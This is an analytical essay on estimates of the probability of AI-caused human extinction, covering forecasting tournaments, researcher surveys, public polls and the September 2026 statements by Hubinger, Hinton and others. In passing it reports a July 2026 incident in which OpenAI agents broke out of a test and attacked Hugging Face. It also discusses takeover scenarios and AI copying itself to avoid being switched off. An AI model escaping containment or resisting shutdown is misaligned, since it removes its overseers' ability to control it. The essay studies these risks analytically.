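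He thought the first explanation had failed. Participants spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the project and largely understood each other's arguments by the end, but their estimates barely changed.

To test the second, the researchers looked for events that would settle the matter by 2030. They asked people how likely each event was and how they would change their estimate if it happened or didn't. From these answers they calculated how much learning the outcome of each event should narrow the gap on average. The most useful event would narrow the 25-point gap by only about 1 percentage point.

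One of the more informative questions was whether an independent body such as METR, which tests AI systems, would conclude by 2030 that a leading model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. The sceptics said that this would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1%. They gave it only about a 1% chance, so on average they expected to learn almost nothing from the question. Still, their answer shows that some near-term evidence would make them ten times more worried.

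Karger found more support for the last two explanations. Both groups were confident that AI would exceed human performance in at least 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 (the sceptics gave this a 90% chance and the concerned group 88%). Their estimates of the chance of a very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years were also fairly similar, at 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned group. Karger concluded that much of the disagreement is about when the danger will come.

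The thousand-year question covered more outcomes than the question about 2100, including cases in which AI halved the population and greatly reduced human wellbeing. Someone could therefore think extinction by AI very unlikely in any century and still give 30% to the broader set of outcomes over a thousand years. If both questions had covered the same events, the sceptics' average annual risk after 2100 would be about thirty times their average before it, while the concerned group would expect most of the danger this century. The disagreement is partly about timing, but probably less so than the closeness of 30% and 40% suggests.

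The fourth explanation has independent support from the tournament, where people who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear weapons and disease. There is no obvious technical reason for views on machine learning to predict views on smallpox, but a general sense of how fragile the world is could produce both.

### How the early forecasts turned out

By mid-2025 the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares these answers with the forecasts. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more so. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual results on three tests for language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students.

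| AI result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

On average, the experts gave these results a probability of 24.6% and the superforecasters 9.7%. This is evidence that the experts understood AI progress better, but it is weaker evidence than four independent successes would be, because the same burst of progress produced all four results.

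The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters had predicted $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts seem to have expected faster change than the superforecasters in both fields and to have been more accurate in only one.

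Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. But the typical participant did not beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. The rules had an advantage because many questions were about unlikely events or things that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than the typical participant's, but it still did not beat extending the trend.

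The researchers also checked whether people whose short-range forecasts were more accurate had given higher or lower estimates of long-term risk. All the correlations were close to zero, so the results so far favour neither the experts' 6% nor the superforecasters' 1%.

Expectations of slow AI progress explain at most part of the superforecasters' low extinction estimates. In a survey after the tournament, the organisers asked people to suppose that cheap AI able to substitute fully for human labour, or something just as transformative, arrived by 2070. Among the 78 superforecasters who answered, the median probability of extinction caused by AI by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, while among the AI specialists it rose from 2% to 6%. The typical superforecaster would thus have stayed far below 10% even if certain that such AI was coming. However, people had to give a single answer covering AI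 that arrives in 2028 and AI that arrives in 2069, and an early arrival could be more dangerous because it leaves less time to prepare.

### Whether forecasting skill carries over to extinction

People who trust the superforecasters' low figures usually cite their record. Between 2011 and 2015, IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, held a tournament with hundreds of questions about world events, and Tetlock's team, the Good Judgment Project, won it. *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014) reports that the project's best methods of combining forecasts were on the right side of 50% in 86.2% of daily forecasts and beat the average of an untrained control group by 60%.

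Some of the habits behind such results, such as reading definitions closely and starting from how often similar things have happened, should help with any question. Alexander, who had put the chance that AI would cause human extinction at 33%, gave this weight. He noticed that the tournament's participants gave sensible answers wherever there was a long historical record. For example, past centuries suggest about a 20% chance of a very large natural epidemic by 2100. The experts said 8% and the superforecasters 4%, which is reasonable if modern medicine helps. He disagreed with them about AI, but still lowered his estimate to between 20% and 25%.

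The difficulty is that the questions in the IARPA tournament were very different from the question of extinction by 2100. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* explains that the IARPA questions generally looked more than a month but less than a year ahead. The people who set them chose questions for which a reasonable answer lay between 10% and 90%. Extinction by 2100 was 78 years away at the time of the 2022 tournament, has no precedent, and has a probability that most participants put well below 10%. Someone who is excellent at telling 30% from 60% may still be unable to tell 0.4% from 3%.

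Events can't settle such a disagreement either. Suppose one person gives a 1% chance of extinction by 2100, another gives 6%, and humanity survives. The first gave survival 99% and the second gave it 94%, so the result favours the first by a factor of

$$\frac{0.99}{0.94} \approx 1.05$$

which is almost nothing. It would take about 45 independent trials of this kind, all ending in survival, to favour the first person by ten to one.

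Skilled forecasters disagree about AI risk. A commenter on the institute's announcement looked at forecasters whom Alexander had singled out for strong results in his yearly contests. They included the forecasting group Samotsvety and the site Metaculus, both of which gave higher estimates of AI risk than the typical superforecaster in the tournament. The commenter admits that this is a tiny sample from overlapping social circles, but it is enough to show that forecasters with good records don't all give low estimates.

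The superforecasters' record is perhaps a reason to take their arguments seriously, but it doesn't justify choosing their 1% estimate over the experts' 6%, particularly since the experts were just as accurate on the questions answered so far.

### The institute's 2026 panel

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a regular panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the results of a round held between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The main event the panel forecast was a catastrophe directly caused by AI that kills over a tenth of the world's population within five years. The panel gave separate estimates for a slow scenario, in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and a rapid one, in which it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

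| Experts' median for an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The 10% in the last column is an estimate for a global catastrophe over more than seventy years, assuming rapid progress. The institute did not ask about extinction in this round. In 2022, the AI specialists' median estimate for extinction from AI was a quarter of their median for catastrophe. If the same ratio held for the 2026 panel, 10% would correspond to about 2.5% for extinction, but that ratio comes from different people answering four years earlier.

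The new estimates show no sign of the sharp rise one might have expected. In 2022 the AI specialists gave 12% for nearly the same event by 2100, without assuming rapid progress. The fall from 12% to 10% means little because the panels had different members.

The panel also estimated the risk of a catastrophe from any cause. In the rapid world, the experts' median estimate was 15% by 2100, and the median expert attributed about two-thirds of the total risk to AI. In the slow world, AI's share was about 30%. If the 2% risk from AI is 30% of the total, the total is a little under 7%. Subtracting AI's part leaves about 5 percentage points for other causes in both worlds, although arithmetic with medians is only rough.

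Some panel members doubted that anyone can make this subtraction. They argued that AI is becoming so involved in every other danger that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. Others thought the main non-AI dangers were substantial on their own. Both optimists and pessimists thought faster AI progress would raise the risk by leaving governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would come first and frighten governments into acting before a tenth of humanity had died.

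## Surveys that ask AI researchers for a probability of extinction

The tournament's AI figures came from about 30 specialists who had months to revise them. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, instead surveys large numbers of AI researchers, who can answer in about 15 minutes. It has run its survey four times, with 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in December 2024. It published the results of the latest round in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

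According to the Hungarian news site Portfolio, AI Impacts ran that round by emailing 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading AI research venues in 2023. About 10% replied (2,052 people), and AI Impacts dropped those it had invited by mistake. The median answer to the main question about extinction was 10%, up from 5% in 2023, and the mean was 18.3%.

### Extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment"

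The main question is how likely it is that progress in AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 10% is therefore the combined probability of extinction and of disempowerment, which need not involve any deaths. Journalists often leave out the second half of the question, as Gizmodo did in its report on the 2023 round, *Researchers Say There’s a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction*.

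Grace lists this among the survey's most serious limitations in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. She chose the broad wording to cover every outcome that would effectively end humanity's story, but she therefore can't tell how much of the probability is for literal extinction. She suspects that the share is low, because some respondents commented on other dangers and AI researchers seem to worry more about those. If the typical respondent thought that a third of these outcomes would kill everyone, the 10% would shrink to about 3% for extinction, but nobody asked respondents for that share. When asked about literal extinction, the AI specialists in the 2022 tournament gave a median of 3% by 2100.

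Respondents also answer an older question about the long-run effects of AI. They suppose that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, then divide 100% among five outcomes for humanity. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that in the 2016 round, the median was 5% for the worst outcome and 20% for the best. Grace treats this question as a check on the main one because the answers are similar. But its worst outcome is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", which is at least as vague as the main question, so we can't infer from the agreement how many researchers expect people to die out.

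### No date on the main question

AI Impacts randomly assigns each respondent one of three versions of the main question. The medians below come from the 2023 round, which *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) describes in full.

| Version | Cause | Time limit | Median in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | Future advances in AI | None | 5% |
| Control | Human inability to control advanced AI | None | 10% |
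| Century | Future advances in AI | 100 years | 5% |

Failing to control AI is only one of the ways in which advances in AI could ruin humanity, so the control version can't have a higher probability than the general one. Yet its median answer was twice as high. Different people answered the two versions, so the inconsistency is in the group's answers rather than any one researcher's. Perhaps naming a mechanism made the outcome easier to imagine.

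Limiting the question to a century did not change the median. Researchers may think the danger will come within a hundred years if it comes at all, or they may have paid little attention to the limit. Grace infers from the three versions that the median researcher sees at least a 5% risk over all time. That is correct, but it can't tell us the risk in the next few decades, because someone who is sure that AI will do no lasting harm before 2150 can still answer 10% to the general version.

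It is hard to date the risk from the researchers' other forecasts, because similar questions get very different answers. AI Impacts asked when there would be an even chance of machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the researchers gave 2061 in 2016, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in the latest round. But when it asked when machines could take over every occupation, the answer in the latest round was 2098. The gap between the two answers was 69 years in 2023, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) uses it as an example of how strongly wording affects such surveys.

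Suppose such machines are certain to arrive eventually and have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe as soon as they do. The risk then reaches 5% in 2042 on the first set of dates and in 2098 on the second. The survey gives no reason to prefer either set, so it can't supply a probability for the next thirty years.

AI Impacts asked how much concern various scenarios deserve over the next thirty years. According to Portfolio, 46% of researchers thought that a powerful AI with badly chosen goals deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 83% for AI that makes it easier to spread false information. In October 2026 the publication Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers how plausible it was that AI able to improve itself would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 30.4% found this very plausible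 and another 33.3% somewhat plausible. These answers show that many researchers don't think the danger is remote. However, a "major risk" could mean a 1% chance or a 50% chance, and it needn't be a risk of extinction.

### Round numbers and a long tail

A quarter of the researchers in the latest round answered 1% or less, and a quarter answered 25% or more, including some who answered 100%. The writer Hanania concludes from this, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, that the field can't agree on anything. That seems slightly too strong, because about three-quarters of respondents gave at least 1%, which would be alarming for any other technology. But their estimates do differ widely, which the median alone doesn't show.

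Many researchers see a real chance of both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes, so the spread in their estimates isn't simply a division between optimists and pessimists. In 2023, Grace and colleagues found that 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from machines that outperform people were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Many of the pessimists also saw a real chance of an extremely good one.

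People who have to name a probability on the spot tend to pick a round number, such as 1%, 5%, 10% or 50%, so the median can jump when only a few answers change. In the latest survey, 51% of respondents across the three versions gave 10% or more, which made the median 10%. If two in every hundred had written 5% instead, the median would probably have been 5%, the same as in the general version in 2023. The median doubled between the two surveys, but the mean rose by only about an eighth, from 16.2% to 18.3%. Researchers seem to have become somewhat more worried, but not twice as worried. Some of the change may also come from differences in who replied, because the response rate fell from 15% to 10%.

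Language models also tend to answer about 10%. Kauk put the general version of the question to 241 models from 33 developers, and their median estimate was 10.0%. The middle 90% of their estimates ran from 3.5% to 15.8%, a far narrower range than the researchers'. The models learned from overlapping collections of human writing, in which people discuss AI risk at length and often mention 10%. Their agreement probably reflects that writing, so their answers should not be counted as 241 independent opinions.

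### Who replies, and Grace's answers to the critics

Nine out of ten people AI Impacts contacted for its latest survey didn't respond. If researchers who are worried about AI are more likely to respond, the results will overstate how worried the field is. Grace's published answers to this concern are mostly about the 2023 survey, but she says the method is nearly the same each time.

Some of the complaints rest on misunderstandings. Only about a quarter of respondents answered the question about the next hundred years because the rest received one of the other two versions, but critics assumed that the rest had skipped it. Of the people who answered anything in 2023, 95% reached the last page. Grace calculates that even in the worst case, where the 5% who left early were the least worried about AI, the median answer would still be 5%. The true median would then be the answer now at about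 the 47.5th percentile, which is also 5%.

She thinks the low response rate is normal for such a large survey. An analysis of 199 surveys found a median rate of 26%, but the expected rate for surveys with more than 20,000 invitations is about 10%. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk, so most people couldn't have known that extinction would come up. AI Impacts also paid respondents, typically $50, to attract people with no special interest in the subject.

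The best evidence against the charge of bias comes from a question about how much respondents had thought about the social effects of machines smarter than people. Only 10.3% said it was a particular interest of theirs. Among those who had thought about it "a little" or "very little", the median estimate was still 5%, so campaigners can't have produced that result. Researchers who had thought about it a lot gave similar or somewhat higher numbers. But the many respondents who had given the question little thought gave about the same figure as everyone else, and it is hard to see what expertise their figure draws on.

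Known differences in who replies could bias the results in more than one direction. Women were about two-thirds as likely to take part as the average invitee and expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad. People with a first degree from Asia were also less likely to take part, but gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* suggests that such surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about what their field can achieve. The latest round probably also has too few people from the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues where AI Impacts finds people to invite.

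How much could all this matter? In a discussion of the 2023 results under *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, one commenter noted that some groups were about 1.5 times as likely to reply as others, and thought that a reported 40% of worried researchers might really be 30% or 50%. Suppose that people who put the risk at 10% or more were 1.5 times as likely to reply in the latest round. Their true share would be

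$$\frac{0.51/1.5}{0.51/1.5 + 0.49} \approx 41\%$$

and the median would drop below 10%. A modest bias would thus be enough to undo the headline change, although it would leave a great many researchers who see a substantial risk.

In another large survey, O'Donovan and colleagues asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about what worried them, and only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. AI Impacts criticises that survey for its 4% response rate and for a selection of invitees that outsiders can't check. But the two surveys' results could both be accurate, because someone can give a 10% chance to disaster decades from now and still be more worried about fake videos this year.

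The critics have a stronger objection when they say that expertise in building AI doesn't include any tested ability to predict what it will do to humanity. Grace agrees that the forecasts are probably unreliable. She defends publishing them because people used to say that nobody who works in AI is worried, and because governments have to act on somebody's guess. The survey does refute the claim that nobody is worried, but a few hundred worried researchers are enough to do that, whether or not their estimates are right.

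### Audiences that chose the topic, and the public

Surveys of people who have chosen to work on the danger produce much higher numbers. In February 2026 the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leading figures in AI safety and existential risk, surveyed its attendees beforehand. The 59 who let the organisers share their answers gave a median of 25% and a mean of 34% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports even higher estimates from the audience at a public event about AI risk at Harvard University, with a median of about 50% before the event and about 70% after it.

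| Who answered | Event and period | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI, no time limit | 10% | 18.3% |
| Summit attendees, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 25% | 34% |
| Harvard audience, before the event | As for the AI researchers, if AI development goes on unimpeded | about 50% | 50.5% |

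The summit's figure is more than twice the researchers' median, even though it counts only extinction before a deadline and theirs has no time limit. The attendees answered more than a year later, after much progress in AI, but the main reason is surely selection. People who believe that AI might end humanity are more likely to work on preventing it, and people who think the idea is nonsense don't go to the summit.

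AI safety researchers can give much higher estimates than the field as a whole just because people who already think the risk is high are more likely to go into safety. Suppose a quarter of all researchers put the risk at 1%, half at 10% and a quarter at 40%, and that those who say 40% are ten times as likely as the others to go into AI safety. About 77% of the people in AI safety will then say 40%, so their median estimate will be 40%, compared with 10% in the whole field. *four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* compares surveys of such groups to asking specialists in the philosophy of religion whether God exists. Most of those specialists are theists, but that is poor evidence that most philosophers are.

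None of this shows that the attendees are wrong. They have presumably thought about the question much longer than most people who publish machine learning papers, and some may have taken up the work because the arguments persuaded them. But a survey can't separate what they have learned since then from what they already believed. The 2008 conference poll had the same problem.

Polls of the public seldom ask for a numerical probability. In October 2025, YouGov asked 1,770 American adults how likely AI was to destroy humanity, and 53% said somewhat or very likely, according to the SmarterArticles blog post *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). In mid-September 2026, when warnings from AI company staff were in the headlines, Public First polled 2,064 American adults for Politico. It found that 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a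 moderate one (The Blaze, *Poll*, 2026). *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (Common Dreams, 2026) adds these three groups together.

That 63% includes people who are nearly certain of disaster and people who might put it at 2%, because the poll didn't define "moderate". It can't be compared with the researchers' 10%, which is a probability rather than a share of people. Attitudes to policy are a little easier to compare. In the Politico poll, 48% wanted to pause AI development. Among the researchers in December 2024, 34% favoured slower progress over the next five years and just as many favoured faster progress. But a pause is a stronger measure than slower progress, and the researchers answered almost two years earlier.

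### Percentages and odds

The format in which people answer may matter more than who they are. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament, also surveyed educated members of the public. When it asked them for the probability of human extinction as a percentage, they typically said a few per cent. In another version, people first saw the odds of some unlikely events, including a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then completed the phrase "1 in X". According to AI Impacts, these answers were lower by a factor of almost a million, a drop that would turn 3% into roughly 1 in 30 million.

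The lower answers aren't obviously better. Ord puts the risk of existential catastrophe from asteroids and comets at one in a million over the next century, so 1 in 30 million for extinction from every cause looks far too low. The examples may have steered people towards tiny numbers, just as a box marked "%" steers them towards whole numbers between 0 and 100. The "1 in X" format is also confusing, because a larger X means a smaller risk. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis*, a 2023 guide for statisticians, advises against using it to compare risks and notes that people find "1 in 20" more threatening than "5%". The guide is about how people read numbers, though, and nothing in it would explain a millionfold difference between answers.

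The experiment both changed the format and added the examples, so we can't tell which change had the effect. Readers commenting on *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* proposed repeating the experiment with each change tested separately. An employee of the institute replied that the size of the effect had surprised the team. The employee guessed that it would be smaller among the tournament's participants, because most of the experts had already formed considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities.

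AI researchers fall somewhere between those groups, because they are comfortable with numbers but many of them have hardly thought about extinction. Grace doubts that the effect undermines her survey. She argues that a respondent who believed the risk was 0.0001% and felt obliged to enter a whole number would write 0 or 1, not 5. Many respondents also answered 10%, 25% or 50%, and it would be odd if all of them meant a tiny probability. She adds that people who have thought harder about the subject, and so have had more chances to compare it with other rare events, don't give lower figures. Researchers have also seen the effect only once.

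The experiment suggests that, at least among the public, many people have no number in mind until somebody asks, and then base one on the scale or examples they are shown. Her first argument assumes instead that respondents start with a tiny number and round it. Someone who feels that extinction is unlikely but worth taking seriously might choose 5% on a scale from 0 to 100, but one in ten million when shown a list of freak accidents. The experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues may have done something similar when they put every one of 24 very different AI risks above 5%, although the study's threshold for a catastrophe was low enough that they could have meant those estimates.

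Nobody has yet run the experiment on AI researchers, so its effect on the 10% median is unknown. A simple version would ask each researcher in both formats and then show them their two answers. A researcher who writes 10% but also agrees that extinction is less likely than a fatal lightning strike would have to revise one of those answers. If they still say 10% after the comparison, there is more reason to treat the figure as a probability, for example by multiplying it by the number of lives at stake. Otherwise, it is safer to read it as a sign that the researcher takes the danger seriously.

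## The September 2026 claim of more than 10% within a decade

In September 2026, another 10% estimate became famous, from one person's post on the social network X. AI researchers' earlier 10% estimates were for extinction or permanent disempowerment, mostly with no deadline, while the new one was for everyone dying within ten years.

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. In a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), he wrote that AI's developers sincerely fear it "could kill us all" before the end of the decade. The next day Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, said that Coxon was right. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* quotes him as putting the chance at ">10%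 within the next decade". He added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for making superintelligence pursue the goals people intend.

According to Financial Express, Hubinger presented the figure as his personal view, not as a forecast by Anthropic, and later said that today's AI models carry little risk. International Business Times Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) quotes him explaining that he is worried about "superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems build more capable successors with less and less human help.

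That evening the BBC programme *Newsnight* asked Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on machine learning, whether he agreed that AI had a more than 10% chance of killing all humans within a decade. He replied that nobody knows how to estimate the chance but that 10% seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", according to NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'* (2026).

### Different events and deadlines

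News reports soon mixed these statements up. Coxon gave the end of the decade as a deadline but no probability, while Hubinger gave a probability with a later deadline, 2036. A summary at the top of the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* combines Hubinger's number with Coxon's deadline, and the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *“AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近* (2026), attributes the 10% to Coxon. Moving the deadline for a 10% risk from September 2036 to the end of 2030 more than doubles the average annual risk, from about 1.05% to about 2.4%.

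Other well-known researchers joined in, often with a different event in mind.

| Person | Event | Horizon | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon | AI kills everyone | End of the decade | None given |
| Hubinger | AI kills everyone | Ten years | Above 10% |
| Hinton | AI kills everyone | Ten years | 10% "not unreasonable" |
| Christiano, September | Irreversible loss of control | "Very near term" | "Meaningful" |
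| Christiano, later lectures | AI takeover, if people build AI as fast as they can | None given | About 50% |
| Nanda | Extinction | None given | At least 10% |
| Irving | Extinction | None given | About 50% |
| LeCun | Extinction | None given | No number, but no concern |

Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation the same week. Raj's *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks* quotes his statement about loss of control, and Mint's *After Anthropic's Jacob Coxon, OpenAI's new safety hire Paul Christiano warns AI* quotes him as adding that "most people could die" if it happened. "Most people" could leave hundreds of millions alive, so this is a warning about a global catastrophe and disempowerment more than about extinction. Introducing a series of his lectures later that autumn, Christiano and Wiblin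 (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 50% if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can.

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind and Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, gave their figures in video interviews with the non-profit Palisade Research. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reports that Nanda called his 10% "ridiculously high", meaning that no technology should carry such a risk. The Czech site SMARTmania notes that Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and that people from safety teams are over-represented.

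Yann LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award with Hinton, told *Fortune* that he has "zero concerns" about human extinction, according to *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026). *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) reports that he had earlier called doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. That comparison doesn't give a probability either, since it depends on how likely he thinks a nuclear holocaust is.

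Hinton has given more than one time horizon. He told the BBC that he used to expect the danger in 30 to 50 years, then in 10 to 20, and now perhaps in ten or less. A month later he gave the *Guardian* a 10% to 20% chance of extinction over the coming decades, according to the Chinese column DoNews' *辛顿回怼黄仁勋*. The two answers are consistent only if he thinks at least half of the danger falls in the first ten years.

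### Two probabilities inside the 10%

Hubinger's worry is about superintelligence, so his estimate has to combine the chance that superintelligence arrives by 2036 with the chance that it then kills everyone by 2036:

$$P(\text{extinction by 2036}) = P(\text{arrival by 2036}) \times P(\text{everyone dead by 2036, given arrival})$$

This leaves out extinction through people misusing weaker AI, which would add to the total. Hubinger hasn't said which two numbers he has in mind, and very different pairs give 10%.

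| Superintelligence arrives by 2036 | It then kills everyone by 2036 | Product |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 10% |
| 50% | 20% | 10% |
| 80% | 12.5% | 10% |
| 100% | 10% | 10% |

Anyone who thinks superintelligence has less than a 10% chance of arriving by 2036 therefore has to reject the claim, however dangerous they think superintelligence would be. In *The Precipice*, Ord also multiplied 50% by 20% to get his AI estimate, but he allowed a hundred years for the arrival and counted any loss of control. It is a much stronger claim to apply the same numbers to a ten-year period and count only outcomes in which everyone dies.

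Evidence about the first factor mostly concerns how soon AI could take over AI research. Mint reports that OpenAI expects AI to be capable of this within 18 months, and that Christiano's estimate ranges from several months to several years. He thinks algorithms could then improve more in six months than they have in nearly a decade. But he accepts that the evidence is uncertain, because research may yield less and less for the same effort, or run short of computing power. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes Patel's summary that Christiano sees a one in three chance, if nobody slows down, of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year.

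Other evidence suggests a later date. In AI Impacts' latest survey, researchers gave even odds of machines that can do all human work by 2042 or 2098, depending on the wording of the question. LeCun argues that today's language models can't reach that level at all. He thinks they lack any understanding of the physical world and that researchers need a different design (*Yann LeCun, ex-directeur scientifique de l'IA chez Meta, dit n'avoir aucune crainte*, 2026). He has founded a company to build one, so he has a commercial stake in this view, as OpenAI has in the opposite one. A first factor of 50% seems defensible on this evidence, and so do much lower and higher ones.

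The second factor is harder to estimate. It combines the chance that people lose control, the chance that everyone then dies, and the chance that this happens before the deadline. Christiano's coin flip applies only to the first of these. If superintelligence has an 80% chance of arriving and people have a 50% chance of losing control of it, a quarter of those losses of control would have to kill everyone by 2036 to give 10%.

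The main evidence about control comes from the behaviour of present systems, and people interpret it in opposite ways. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked the company Hugging Face. Christiano argues that the attack unfolded almost as an AI takeover would, except that the agents lacked the ambition to take over and didn't see humans as obstacles. LeCun told *Fortune* that the agents did exactly what people had asked and escaped because their containment was badly designed (De Agostini, 2026, *Yann LeCun contro il CEO di Anthropic Dario Amodei*). Both descriptions can be right. The incident shows that a leading company failed to contain its own agents, which should raise anyone's estimate of the chance of losing control of stronger ones. It is much weaker evidence about whether such agents would go on to kill everyone.

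The ten-year deadline also affects the estimate. If superintelligence has a 50% chance of arriving by 2036, with every year equally likely, and takes three years to kill everyone, it must arrive in the first seven years to cause extinction within the decade. This lowers the 10% to 7%.

The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel gave AI a 5% chance of killing a tenth of humanity by 2050, even assuming that it matches the best humans by 2030. Hubinger's figure is twice as high, for a far worse event and a nearer deadline, and he doesn't assume that superintelligence will arrive. He may know things about unreleased models that the panel didn't, but he hasn't published an argument that would let others check his estimate.

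### What it would mean for one person

A life table lists the chance that a person of each age dies before their next birthday. The first two columns of figures below are rounded from recent US life tables published by the National Center for Health Statistics. The other two show what a 10% risk over ten years would add.

| Age | Ordinary risk of death, one year | Ordinary risk, ten years | Yearly risk with 1.05% added | Average loss of life from the 10% |
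|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.1% | 1.5% | about 1.2% | 5 years |
| 45 | 0.3% | 4 to 5% | about 1.4% | 3 years |
| 75 | 3% | nearly 40% | about 4% | 9 months |

If Hubinger is right, a 25-year-old's risk of dying this year is about ten times what the life table shows, or about the risk of an American in their early sixties. AI would be by far the most likely cause of death for young adults over the next decade. For a 75-year-old, AI would add about a third to the existing yearly risk of death.

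The last column multiplies 10% by the years of life a person would lose if extinction came at a random point in the decade. A 25-year-old can expect to live about 54 more years, so they would lose about 49 years if they died in the middle of the decade, and 10% of that is roughly five years.

These figures are averages over the decade, so the risk could be far lower in the next twelve months and far higher in a later year. The comparison also leaves out most of what makes extinction bad, since a 75-year-old might care much more about their grandchildren's deaths than about losing nine months of their own life.

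### A number without a method

Scribner points out that there is no scientific way to work out the odds of AI killing everyone. Hinton agrees, and told CNN in August that anyone who gives such a probability is "really just making a wild guess". Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, complained that Hinton's figure is based on neither science nor research. According to DoNews, Hinton answered that he wants to convey that something extremely serious could really happen, not to make a prediction. He added that you wouldn't get into a car if someone told you it had a 10% chance of overturning.

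If the 10% only means "take this seriously", as this reply implies, nobody should multiply it by the number of lives at stake or anything else, and the table above is only illustrative. The car comparison also works only if the number is roughly right, since people get into cars every day despite a tiny chance of overturning.

No method yields a low number either. Anyone who says the risk is too small to bother with is also making an estimate, with the same lack of evidence. Hinton told the BBC that it would be "very foolish" to think the risk was as low as 1%, according to NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?*. But if nobody knows how to estimate the risk, it is hard to see how he can rule out 1%. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament spent months on the question, and their median estimate for extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38%.

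Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* argues that precise-looking figures draw attention away from the pathways to disaster and the assumptions behind the calculation. That criticism fairly applies to Hubinger's post, which gives only one figure and describes no pathway.

Ghaffary's *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI* describes suspicions that AI companies exaggerate the danger to advertise how powerful their products are or to attract rules that would hamper smaller rivals. LeCun worries about the second motive but calls talk of AI killing everyone the worst marketing campaign imaginable. Coxon had just given up his job, and Samuel Marks of Anthropic wrote that more senior employees tend to be more concerned, according to TechCentral.ie's *So, we're back to 'AI killing us all'*. That suggests the fear is sincere, but motives are weak evidence here because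 sincere people can still be wrong.

### Whether anything could refute it

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objects that scientific claims have to be falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation could prove them wrong. She told CNN reporters, whose article Scripps News published, that unfalsifiable claims resemble religious arguments.

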